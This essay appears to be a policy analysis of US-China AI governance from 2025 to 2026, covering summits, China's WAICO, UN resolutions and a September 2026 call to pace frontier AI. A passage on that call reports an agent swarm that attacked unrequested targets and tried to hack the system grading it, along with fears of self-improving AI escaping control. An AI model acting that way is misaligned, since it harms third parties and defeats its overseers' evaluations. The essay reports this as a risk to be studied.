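In Paris in February 2025, China signed the summit's final statement, while the United States and Britain declined for nearly opposite reasons. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. The United States wanted less talk of risk, and Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

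This episode counts against the Chinese theory that Washington seeks guardrails when its lead is small. Weeks earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that persuaded many observers that China could compete at the frontier. If the theory were right, American interest in safety talks should have risen, but it fell, and the change of president explains that better than the technological gap does. The episode supports another Chinese complaint reported by Geopolitechs, that American commitments may not survive a change in domestic politics.

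China's signing of the Paris summit statement was weak evidence that it was concerned about safety. Signing required no sacrifice, fitted China's 2023 call for wider access to AI, and put China with the majority while the United States declined to sign.

A year later, all three countries signed in New Delhi. The official text from the AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 89 endorsing countries and organizations, while Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives 88. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* gives 91, not counting the United States, and describes the American endorsement as noteworthy after the refusal in Paris.

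The text had changed enough to make agreement easy. It does not contain the word "safety". It refers to security in AI systems, but recommends "industry-led voluntary measures" and repeatedly describes its own projects as voluntary. China could support its language on wider access, and the United States could sign without accepting any regulation.

Kratsios (2026), who led the American delegation, made clear that the endorsement had limits. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, he said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. He argued that a focus on safety and speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. Chinese critics of Western-led rules make a similar argument, but Kratsios used it to promote American technology. He announced financing to help developing countries buy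 it and an initiative on industry-led standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

Kratsios said that the United States did not want to impose global standards, but he also spoke of America "setting the gold standard for AI". A Chinese official could conclude that Washington still hoped to shape the rules, but through exports rather than summits.

### The network after its change of name

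The institutes kept working together as the politics shifted, but their group dropped "safety" from its name. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists the same ten members as in 2024. The United States remains a member, although it renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

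The network's current work is technical. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a 2026 meeting in Seoul and the network's first guidance on best practice. The guidance is for independent testers and does not limit what anyone may build. It covers how to define the purpose of a test, choose suitable tasks, draw out a model's abilities and keep records that make results comparable.

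Even so, this work offers some support for the suspicion about shaping standards. The network wants "internationally recognised approaches", but its ten members write them, and the guidance builds on a document from the American standards agency. The guidance is public, however, so Chinese testers can use or criticize it without showing anyone their models. Canada's institute has argued that testers should be as open as possible about their methods while withholding dangerous details, such as data on biological weapons. That openness gives China access to the methods but no say in choosing them.

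### China's counterpart body

China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), its counterpart to the safety institutes, at an event alongside the Paris summit. The association grew out of several years of work by Chinese scientists and policy advisers. Singer and colleagues trace Chinese experts' worries about catastrophic AI risks to the late 2010s. The Bletchley summit gave those concerns more standing in China, and the new British and American institutes gave the experts a model to adapt.

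At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese safety institute. Over the following months, groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed for the role, and some set up websites that claimed it. In September, Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations that named a Chinese research network as the rough equivalent of a safety institute. The official launch came five months later.

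The Chinese government supported an association of institutions instead of choosing one of them. Its founders include Tsinghua and Peking universities, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is now on the American Entity List. The association has its address at Tsinghua, and many of its leading figures come from there, including Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who has warned that AI could eliminate humanity. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, introduced the association internationally. An official from China's main economic planning agency has confirmed that the government backs it, according to AI Frontiers, though its exact place in the state is unclear.

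CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website in 2025. The British institute had more than 100 staff and began with £50 million a year. CnAISDA also had no mandate to test frontier models, though some of its members test them. One of those members, CAICT, launched a new round of safety evaluations in 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A foreign institute that wanted to compare results would have to deal with those members.

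The association's name and founding document show some attention to foreign readers. "Safety" comes before "development" in the English name but after it in the Chinese. The English text of the document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could cause catastrophe, while the Chinese text calls only for early warnings. The difference may be loose translation, but the English version sounds closer to what ministers had agreed at Seoul. Both versions propose putting the United Nations at the centre of AI safety governance, with national institutes in a supporting role.

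Singer and colleagues make a persuasive case that the government supported CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a part in international discussions, while the experts who built it appear sincerely worried about catastrophic risks. Creating CnAISDA committed Beijing to little, because the body has no staff and no power over Chinese companies. Its creation is therefore weak evidence about whether the government would accept limits on AI.

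CnAISDA's later activity is more encouraging. It hosted the first plenary session on safety at Shanghai's annual AI conference in 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. In July 2026 it held a private meeting there on testing, standards and critical infrastructure. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) reports that more than 70 people took part, including members of British and American delegations to the conference. Participants discussed whether countries could recognize each other's safety standards, and Yao argued for open methods and tests that others can reproduce.

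The institute's account still describes CnAISDA as "representing China", which remains the best description of its function. It is an opening only in that Western testers now have a recognized way to reach Chinese researchers who study the same dangers. If the network offered those researchers observer status on a single project, as Adan and colleagues proposed in 2024, its members would learn whether the researchers can share methods and results as well as attend meetings.

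## The rival UN resolutions and China's new AI organisation

The ten members of the safety institutes' network chose whom to work with, but in the United Nations General Assembly all 193 member countries have a vote. Most of them have no frontier AI developer, so their governments have more to gain from access to AI than from tests of frontier models. In 2024, the United States and China each led a resolution on AI in the Assembly and wanted these countries' support.

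### Two resolutions that both governments backed

In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, which the United States had drafted to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. Governments endorsed testing and safeguards throughout a system's life, and agreed that nobody should use AI that cannot comply with human rights law. The resolution did not cover military AI.

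In July, the Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on capacity-building, which means helping countries with little AI of their own obtain computing power, skills and models. Basu notes that the resolution linked AI to sustainable development and national sovereignty. It also called for a "non-discriminatory business environment", a milder form of China's complaint, in its 2023 Initiative, about coercive measures.

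China co-sponsored the American resolution, the United States supported the Chinese one, and both passed without a vote. Neither government rejected a text merely because its rival had written it. But this support is weak evidence of trust, because the resolutions were not legally binding, so the United States could keep its chip controls and China could keep its rules on what chatbots say.

The two resolutions overlapped a good deal, since the American one also promised help to developing countries. China did more to win support for its own. It and Zambia chair a Group of Friends for AI capacity-building, which Basu says includes eighty countries and UN entities. The group holds seminars and other events, so China has a regular audience among the countries whose votes it wants.

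### Two plans in one week

In America's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, the Trump administration told officials to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies and complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The US government therefore already officially suspected China of wanting to write the rules when China proposed its own organization three days later.

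Premier Li Qiang made that proposal in Shanghai on 26 July, together with a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan covered safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development, and kept the UN at the centre, as earlier Chinese documents had. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese foreign ministry official, said the organization would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

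Americans who feared the proposal could soon find support for their view in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. In *Why China's AI initiative is critically important*, Simon (2025) wrote that a global body would set technical standards, certification rules and safety frameworks that American companies would have to follow. He added that the United States could end up on the defensive if taking part became a condition of selling in some markets. Simon teaches at Duke University and was not speaking for Beijing. His article is evidence of what a sympathetic observer expected from such a body and of what China Daily was willing to print.

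The American plan also had a standards policy, which relied on exports. At the New Delhi summit in 2026, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said the United States wanted the world to use "the American AI stack", from the chips upwards. A country that builds its public services on American chips and models will probably adopt American technical standards, even without signing an agreement.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

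In September 2025, Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that he rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", a message he later repeated in New Delhi. He was objecting to more than Chinese influence. A month earlier, the General Assembly had created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which belonged to China. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and only the United States and Paraguay against.

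The panel has so far done little to justify the American fear of central control. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to make policy recommendations in its first report, arguing that these would politicize the evidence. The Global Dialogue also poses little threat to national control, since it has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

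The United States attended the Dialogue's first session, in Geneva in July 2026, but sent a White House adviser instead of a minister. She spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Washington argued heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Beijing presented its cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality.

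Beijing's argument suited the audience. In more than 1,500 written submissions before the session, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. China did not invent the demand for capacity-building, and a proposal that meets it can help poor countries even if China's main aim is influence. But the ranking would also have been convenient for a government that wanted to talk about access instead of limits on frontier models.

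That same week in Geneva, CAICT, the Chinese industry ministry's think tank, invited organizations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and evaluation tools. Unlike the institutes' network, the project is open to anyone. Whether it spreads Chinese priorities will depend on who chooses the tests.

### What the founders signed in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, nine days after the Geneva session ended, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia, Kenya and Kazakhstan among the founders. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, joined within weeks. China's legislature ratified the agreement in November, and a foreign ministry spokesperson put the number of founding members at 38, according to Mchunu (2026), in *China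 Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*. The spokesperson said China was ratifying first to help get the organization running.

Under the agreement, a Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat in Shanghai carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and admit observers, including non-member countries. Any state may join. SESEC lists three priorities: building capacity in developing countries, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists more technical functions, including harmonizing standards and making different AI systems work together.

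Neither account mentions a power to inspect a laboratory, license a model or punish a member. The agreement's commitment to national sovereignty would make such powers hard to add. Joining therefore carries little risk, but members get little assurance that anyone else will behave safely.

In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (CEIAS, 2026), Veronika Blablová wrote that little was known about how WAICO would be funded or how it would function. If China pays for most of the staff, it will have influence over the Secretariat whatever the voting rules are. Other members could limit that influence by sharing the costs, though many of them are poor.

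No Western country joined WAICO. India sent officials to the Shanghai conference but was the only founding member of the BRICS group of emerging economies not to join. *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, published by India's World, attributes this to worries about Chinese influence over critical technologies and to poor relations with Beijing. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and Nigeria are also missing from SESEC's list of 37 members, so WAICO cannot yet claim to represent the developing world.

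In July, experts at a meeting described by Tanner and colleagues dismissed WAICO as largely for show, with no clear commitments, few senior signatories and few African participants. They were right about the commitments but underestimated the membership. Ten of the 29 founders are African, and the deputy prime ministers of Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan attended the signing.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, also attended. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative. His presence helped China present WAICO, which is outside the UN, as a support for the UN. Basu had predicted in May that China would use WAICO to settle common positions before taking them to the UN, which would make WAICO both a support for the UN and a voting bloc.

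### The competition for developing countries

At the Shanghai conference, Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars over five years. He also promised cooperation centres with the African Union, the Arab League and other regional groups. The number of training places is modest. If WAICO's 37 other members shared them all equally, each would get about 27 a year, and the offer is open to other developing countries too.

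China's models are a much bigger attraction. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's bid to lead on governance would lack traction without them. Users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models nearly a billion times. According to India's World, developers on OpenRouter, a marketplace offering many companies' models, used Chinese models 78 percent more than American ones in the last week of June 2026. OpenRouter covers only part of the market, but price-conscious developers in poor countries may well make similar choices.

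The United States launched its own coalition, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026, where 34 countries also joined the United States in a statement that favoured growth in AI. Xi complained in Shanghai about "overstretching" national security in AI, and a Chinese research institute cited in PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes the American approach as one of export controls and technology blocs. The charge of forming blocs is fair, because membership of Pax Silica is selective, but China is also building a group around its own technology, though one that is easier to join.

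Both the United States and China have given foreign users of their models reason to worry about losing access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department briefly restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, and many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they would not lose access to American models. Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models. If downloads ended, a country that already had a model's files could keep using them but would not get later versions.

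Some governments have responded by joining both sides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica at a summit and signed the WAICO agreement about three weeks later, and Kenya is a founder of both WAICO and the safety institutes' network. India refused to join WAICO, but Indian start-ups use Chinese models to save money. Basu found in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed China's proposed institutions. That finding is now out of date, but such hedging fits the rest of his account.

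### What WAICO could impose without the American laboratories

Of the Chinese proposals so far, WAICO best fits the suspicion that China wants to shape AI standards. It appeared before most countries had settled their AI rules, it has a secretariat in Shanghai and a role in technical standards, and it sets no hard limits on frontier AI. These features don't show that it can impose standards on anyone.

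According to the UN panel's report, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent. If WAICO limited the size of training runs, American companies could ignore the limit, and it would fall almost entirely on Chinese ones. American officials therefore have little reason to fear that WAICO would directly slow American laboratories.

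WAICO could still affect American companies through its members' markets. Suppose an American company earns $40 million a year in those countries. It would pay $10 million a year for a WAICO certificate. If the certificate instead required changes to its models costing $60 million a year, the company would leave, and Chinese suppliers would probably take its customers. So a demanding standard might do more to divide the market than to change how American models work.

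A technical protocol can spread without anyone requiring it. AI agents that book travel or place orders need a common way to identify themselves and exchange data. Once most shops and banks in a country use one protocol, a foreign company has to support it to do business there. Agreeing on a protocol resembles the stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating if the others do too. A limit on dangerous capabilities is closer to the prisoner's dilemma, because each side could gain by breaking the limit even if the other kept to it.

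| Kind of rule | Why a company would follow it | What WAICO could achieve without American companies |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the capability of models | Fear of inspection and punishment | A limit on Chinese companies, if Beijing enforced it |
| Certificate for sale in member countries | Profit from those markets | Changes that cost less than the market is worth |
| Common protocol for AI agents | Need to work with other systems | Wide adoption, if enough users start early |

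The risk that China will write rules for others is therefore greatest in technical fields that have little to do with catastrophic danger. China seems to know that its chances are best there. At the conference that followed WAICO's founding, it also released an initiative on trust and interoperability among AI agents. Basu Chandola of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, describes China's approach as "selective shaping", focused on technical standards, capacity-building and coalitions of developing countries. The United States has its own initiative on agent standards, and participants in the July meeting thought the two countries might split over these standards.

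WAICO could also help China at the UN, but its 38 members hold only about a fifth of the General Assembly's votes. A majority takes 97 if every country votes, and even a majority could not force an American company to change a model.

### Early norms and the treaty that few supported

Michael Caster of the human rights organization ARTICLE 19, writing for CEIAS, thinks WAICO's influence can exceed its formal powers, because organizations that train officials, convene governments and coordinate research gradually change what people accept as good practice. WAICO's members can also carry Chinese ideas into other forums, he argues, so it does not need to replace them. He fears the result will be more deference to state control of information and less to human rights.

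Blablová is less worried about the organization itself. She sees it mostly as a way to group projects China was already running with individual countries, and expects standards to spread more through Chinese models and infrastructure than through documents. Her account fits the evidence from 2026 better, since WAICO was still becoming operational while Chinese models were already in wide use. Caster's argument concerns effects that would take years to appear, so their absence so far doesn't refute it.

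Some of China's earlier efforts to write global rules had little success. China and Russia proposed a draft treaty against placing weapons in outer space in 2008 and revised it in 2014. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive* points out that few countries supported it, and that even some that wanted binding rules for space did not. It suggests that China's plans for AI could end the same way.

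The comparison is useful mainly for limits on frontier AI. The space treaty asked rival powers to give up military options and could not work unless the United States joined. It also left China free to develop and stockpile ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, one of which it had tested in 2007. Washington could reasonably think the treaty would restrict other countries more than its sponsors. A WAICO limit on powerful models would face the same difficulty. It would have little effect unless American laboratories accepted it, and they would have no reason to accept a limit written in Shanghai.

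WAICO's other work differs because members benefit even if the United States stays away. A Senegalese official can attend a course, and a Malaysian company can use an open model, without American consent. This explains how WAICO gained 38 members within four months, while the space treaty found few supporters in years. But Alicia García Herrero, an economist who also wrote for CEIAS, warns that Chinese companies make almost no visible profit from models that anyone can download. If they began to charge more or keep their best models closed, WAICO would lose much of its appeal.

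WAICO's Council could also promote safety by asking suppliers to publish the results of jailbreak tests before members adopt their models. These tests measure how easily a model can be tricked into ignoring its safeguards. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones, so Chinese companies would bear most of the embarrassment and expense. American officials could learn more about Beijing's motives from its vote on such a rule than from the founding agreement.

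## The September 2026 call to slow frontier AI

A limit on frontier AI can do little unless it binds the American laboratories, and WAICO cannot bind them. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the American laboratory Anthropic, proposed a limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly and said that a worldwide slowdown would require China's cooperation. He also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China so that the American lead would grow. Beijing's main objection was to the chip controls, and President Donald Trump's was to the slowdown.

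### The argument for slowing down

Two developments had persuaded Amodei. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He feared that this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack into the system that was grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

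He used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outside evaluators would confirm it. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He argued that in 2026 an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

The plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as an employee, so they could inspect how it trains models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law made coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones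 "to the extent this is possible". Amodei says the steps might overlap, but a Chinese official could still notice that China comes last, after companies in other countries have discussed the standards.

### Why the essay also asks for chip controls

*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) lists the demands that angered Beijing. Amodei wanted Washington to block sales to China of powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. He also wanted it to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China, which lets companies use advanced chips without importing them. His other demands were action against unauthorized distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and better security at American AI companies.

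He joined these demands to the slowdown because he treats the American lead as the time available for slowing down. In the central passage, quoted by Shultz (2026) in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, he says that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes. If American companies slowed by more than that, he argues, Chinese projects would pull ahead and either take the risks that American companies were avoiding, or avoid them too and be able to dominate democracies militarily.

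If the American lead is seven months, American companies could lose a total of seven months before China caught up, which is less than the year or two that Amodei wants. But if chip controls made Chinese progress a quarter slower than American progress would have been without the slowdown, China would make three years' worth of progress in four years. American companies could then spend an extra 12 months on safety over that period without letting their lead shrink. China would still be seven months behind at the end, so a Chinese official could reasonably call the result a freeze.

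Amodei promised that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice the American lead. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes him as also writing that the controls, if carried out well, would widen that lead significantly over the next three to five years. American companies could use the extra months for safety work or to increase their advantage, and the plan would give Beijing no way to verify which they had chosen.

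Amodei had supported both ideas for some time. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, he said that backing export controls and worrying about a race "aren't really opposed". In May 2026, Anthropic published a paper that urged policymakers to tighten the controls and warned that the chance to "lock in that lead" might not last. The demand for controls therefore came before the call to slow down and did not depend on it. A Chinese reader could see safety as a new argument for an old policy, although Amodei's published work on the dangers of AI goes back to 2016, before Anthropic existed.

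Amodei's argument has weaknesses whatever his motives. Shultz objects that Amodei offers no evidence that Chinese developers would neglect the danger of losing control, and doubts that American companies are "carefully preventing" it. The incident that helped prompt Amodei's essay supports that doubt. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long. He also warns that an overwhelming American lead could convince Chinese leaders that they were running out of time to respond. They might then act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI before the lead became permanent. If so, widening the lead would give safety researchers more time but also increase the risk of war.

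### The Chinese replies

The foreign ministry gave the mildest answer. On 14 September its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that all parties should work together and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The remark leaves open whether China would accept a slowdown on other terms.

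Accounts of the commerce ministry's reply differ. Stan reports that the ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News instead connects the ministry's complaint about an American "monopoly of the AI industry" to an advisory issued a few days earlier, in which three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of malicious distillation. Stan's criticism that the ministry treated an executive's personal blog post as White House policy is fair only if the ministry was answering the essay, because the advisory was an act of the American government.

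Global Times went furthest, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial that said its real aim was to curb China's AI, preserve Washington's hegemony and keep China out of global governance. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) also quotes the editorial's warning that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control". Global Times thus accepted that AI might escape control and used that danger to argue for including China.

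Chinese scholars and industry figures gave more specific reasons. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy observer, saw a contradiction in asking for China's cooperation while trying to slow its progress. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University stressed Anthropic's commercial interest, since cheap Chinese open-source models compete with its closed ones. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, argued that a company gains influence and a higher valuation when people regard it as "strategic infrastructure". Xin Qiang of Fudan University said that AI governance should not become a way to lock in existing advantages (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*).

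The anger among Chinese engineers was more personal. Irene Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) describes a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu likened Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, a comparison Zhang condemns. Liu wrote that he stayed in the race because other companies would build the technology anyway and because DeepSeek shares its models openly. Amodei gives much the same reason for building frontier AI at Anthropic, arguing that China must not get there first.

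The commercial charge has supporters in the United States. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down. But Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX also endorsed the idea, and companies that are behind have little reason to protect Anthropic's lead. All three companies could still gain if stricter rules kept out newcomers and open-source competitors.

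The Chinese critics are most convincing about what the controls would do, since the essay says outright that they are meant to slow China. The chip demands are poor evidence of whether the concern about safety is a pretext, because someone who feared both runaway AI and Chinese power would make them, and so would someone who feared only Chinese power. But Amodei made his call for cooperation much less believable in Beijing by attaching them, as one would expect of any offer bundled with measures that hurt only the recipient. The essay has no good answer to Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, who asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricted China's access to computing power.

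Despite the essay's rejection, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing on 15 September that the two countries should build up a dialogue on AI, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

### What could count against the containment theory

Qi Xijia (2026) soon reported a broader claim in the Global Times article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. Chinese experts said that Americans for and against a slowdown share the aim of containing China and preserving American hegemony. The analyst Ma Jihua said that American officials want to keep the lead and that companies talk of slowing down to stop rivals from closing the gap. He predicted that no company would slow down, because each wants the others to do so while it continues.

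Part of the claim is true. Amodei wrote that he agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the danger of a Chinese lead. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium on the grounds that the United States would lose its edge. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology executives have used the threat from China in Washington, sometimes to argue against safety regulation. A Chinese analyst who sees Americans cite the same threat both for and against a slowdown has reason to be suspicious.

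But a shared aim cannot explain why the two camps disagree. Amodei and Johnson both want the United States to stay ahead, but they differ over how dangerous the technology is and how much speed to give up for safety. If both a call to slow down and a refusal to do so are taken as proof of containment, American behaviour is no longer evidence for or against it. Dulles reasoned this way about Soviet troop cuts. Testing the theory requires naming something that Americans interested only in containment would be unlikely to do.

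| Possible evidence against the theory | Why containment alone would not explain it | Anthropic's record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing down without a Chinese concession | Gives up part of the lead | Delayed one training run by at least six weeks |
| Admitting outside evaluators | Burdens only the American company | Has begun working with them |
| Accepting a smaller American lead | Defeats the purpose of containment | Wants the lead to grow |
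| Offering China chips in return for limits | Helps China advance | Still supports the export controls |

The record is mixed, which suggests that the company wants both safety and an American advantage. The evaluators are the clearest evidence that its concern about safety is real, since a company that only wanted to contain China would gain little by letting outsiders watch how it trains its models.

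Other Americans' positions contradict the claim that everyone on both sides of the American debate shares one aim. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both governments to discuss a slowdown directly and suggested sharing AI research. Shultz wanted Amodei to coordinate with other companies and stop provoking China. These people do not control export policy, so a Chinese official could fairly reply that they matter less than Bessent does.

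Zhang thinks that Chinese analysts tend to miss how sincerely Americans hold their convictions and how fiercely they quarrel. The analysts look for explanations in balance sheets and opinion polls, and expect to find a coordinated plan. At a conference in Seoul in the summer of 2026, she told a Chinese attendee who had worked around AI for years that Amodei simply believes democracies should lead in so powerful a technology. The attendee found this almost too simple to be true. Her account is one observer's impression, but it helps explain why a Chinese analyst might treat a public disagreement among Americans as staged.

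### The claim that restraint helps China

In Washington, the same proposal looked like a favour to Beijing. The day after the essay appeared, Trump said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers. Grech (2026) recounts in *Dario Is Right* that Trump dismissed a slowdown as handing China an advantage and soon afterwards called the premise a "sick conspiracy". The British commentator Elliot Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

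Trump's claim is correct if American companies slow by more than their lead while Chinese companies carry on as before. Amodei's plan is meant to prevent this by limiting the slowdown to the size of the lead. But late-2026 estimates of the lead ranged from about three to nine months, so a six-month slowdown would be safe if the lead were nine months and far too long if it were three. Officials who distrust such estimates have a reason to reject even a carefully limited slowdown.

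The claim is weaker where it assumes that Chinese companies would carry on as before. The newsletter *America First* points out that the case for coordinating with China rests on the idea that China might otherwise overtake the United States, and asks whether the United States could slow down alone. The US government says that Chinese developers extract capabilities from American models. If so, an American slowdown might slow them too. To believe both that China depends on copying and that it would race ahead of a slower America, one has to assume that much of China's progress is independent.

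Whether a limit would help China also depends on its terms. Outside evaluators or a duty to report incidents might delay a company only slightly, and an agreed ceiling would bind China as well. If an official says that every possible limit would help China, the claim has the same defect as the Global Times theory, because no proposal could count as evidence against it.

Chinese warnings about AI meet the same suspicion. Chinese experts who joined a panel on Capitol Hill in the spring of 2026 faced it, although many American scientists fear the danger they discussed. The suspicion has some basis, because a scholar at a Chinese state institution cannot freely contradict Beijing, and an American slowdown would suit China. Checking whether Chinese experts give the same warnings at home helps test it. Singer and colleagues trace Chinese experts' concern about catastrophic risks to the late 2010s,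 long before it could have influenced an American debate about slowing down.

Trump and Global Times could each find support in Amodei's plan because they focused on different parts of it. The slowdown would delay American AI development, while the chip controls would delay China's. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Peter Salib (2026) accepts that Beijing will not sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. He argues that Washington must therefore be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. That might strengthen the American bargaining position, but it would also give Chinese officials another reason to regard pacing as coercion. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China in the Biden White House, calls a deal extremely unlikely for now but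 thinks Washington can take steps to make one more likely later.

### Why a company's proposal is taken for its country's

The president's hostility is strong evidence that Amodei was not speaking for the United States, because a government that had arranged the essay would be unlikely to call its premise a conspiracy two days later. Anthropic had also been bargaining with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, as Shultz notes, even though the company generally supports the armed forces.

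Chinese readers had reasons to see Amodei's call and the US government's actions as part of the same complaint. Amodei asked for things that only a government can do, such as banning exports and policing smugglers, and much of this was already American policy. In the same week, three security agencies issued an advisory on distillation that named Anthropic's Claude among the models that Chinese companies had exploited.

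Ideas also move from companies into policy. Amodei reported in November that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. A Chinese official who dismissed the September essay as one man's opinion would have missed an early sign of where American policy might go.

Americans make the same inference about China, often with less hesitation. Amodei writes of "CCP-associated projects", a phrase that attributes the work of Chinese companies to the Communist Party. The inference is safer about China because the party has more power over Chinese companies than Washington has over American ones. But Liu Shengyu's post, in which he expresses fear of censors and argues with Anthropic, reads like an engineer's own opinion. A statement by a company or its staff is better evidence of a government's intentions when officials repeat it,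 pay for it or write it into rules.

### The steps of 30 November

Ma's prediction that no company would slow down was soon tested. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Smaller-scale research continued. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented these voluntary actions as first steps towards a law that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement. He still wanted the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

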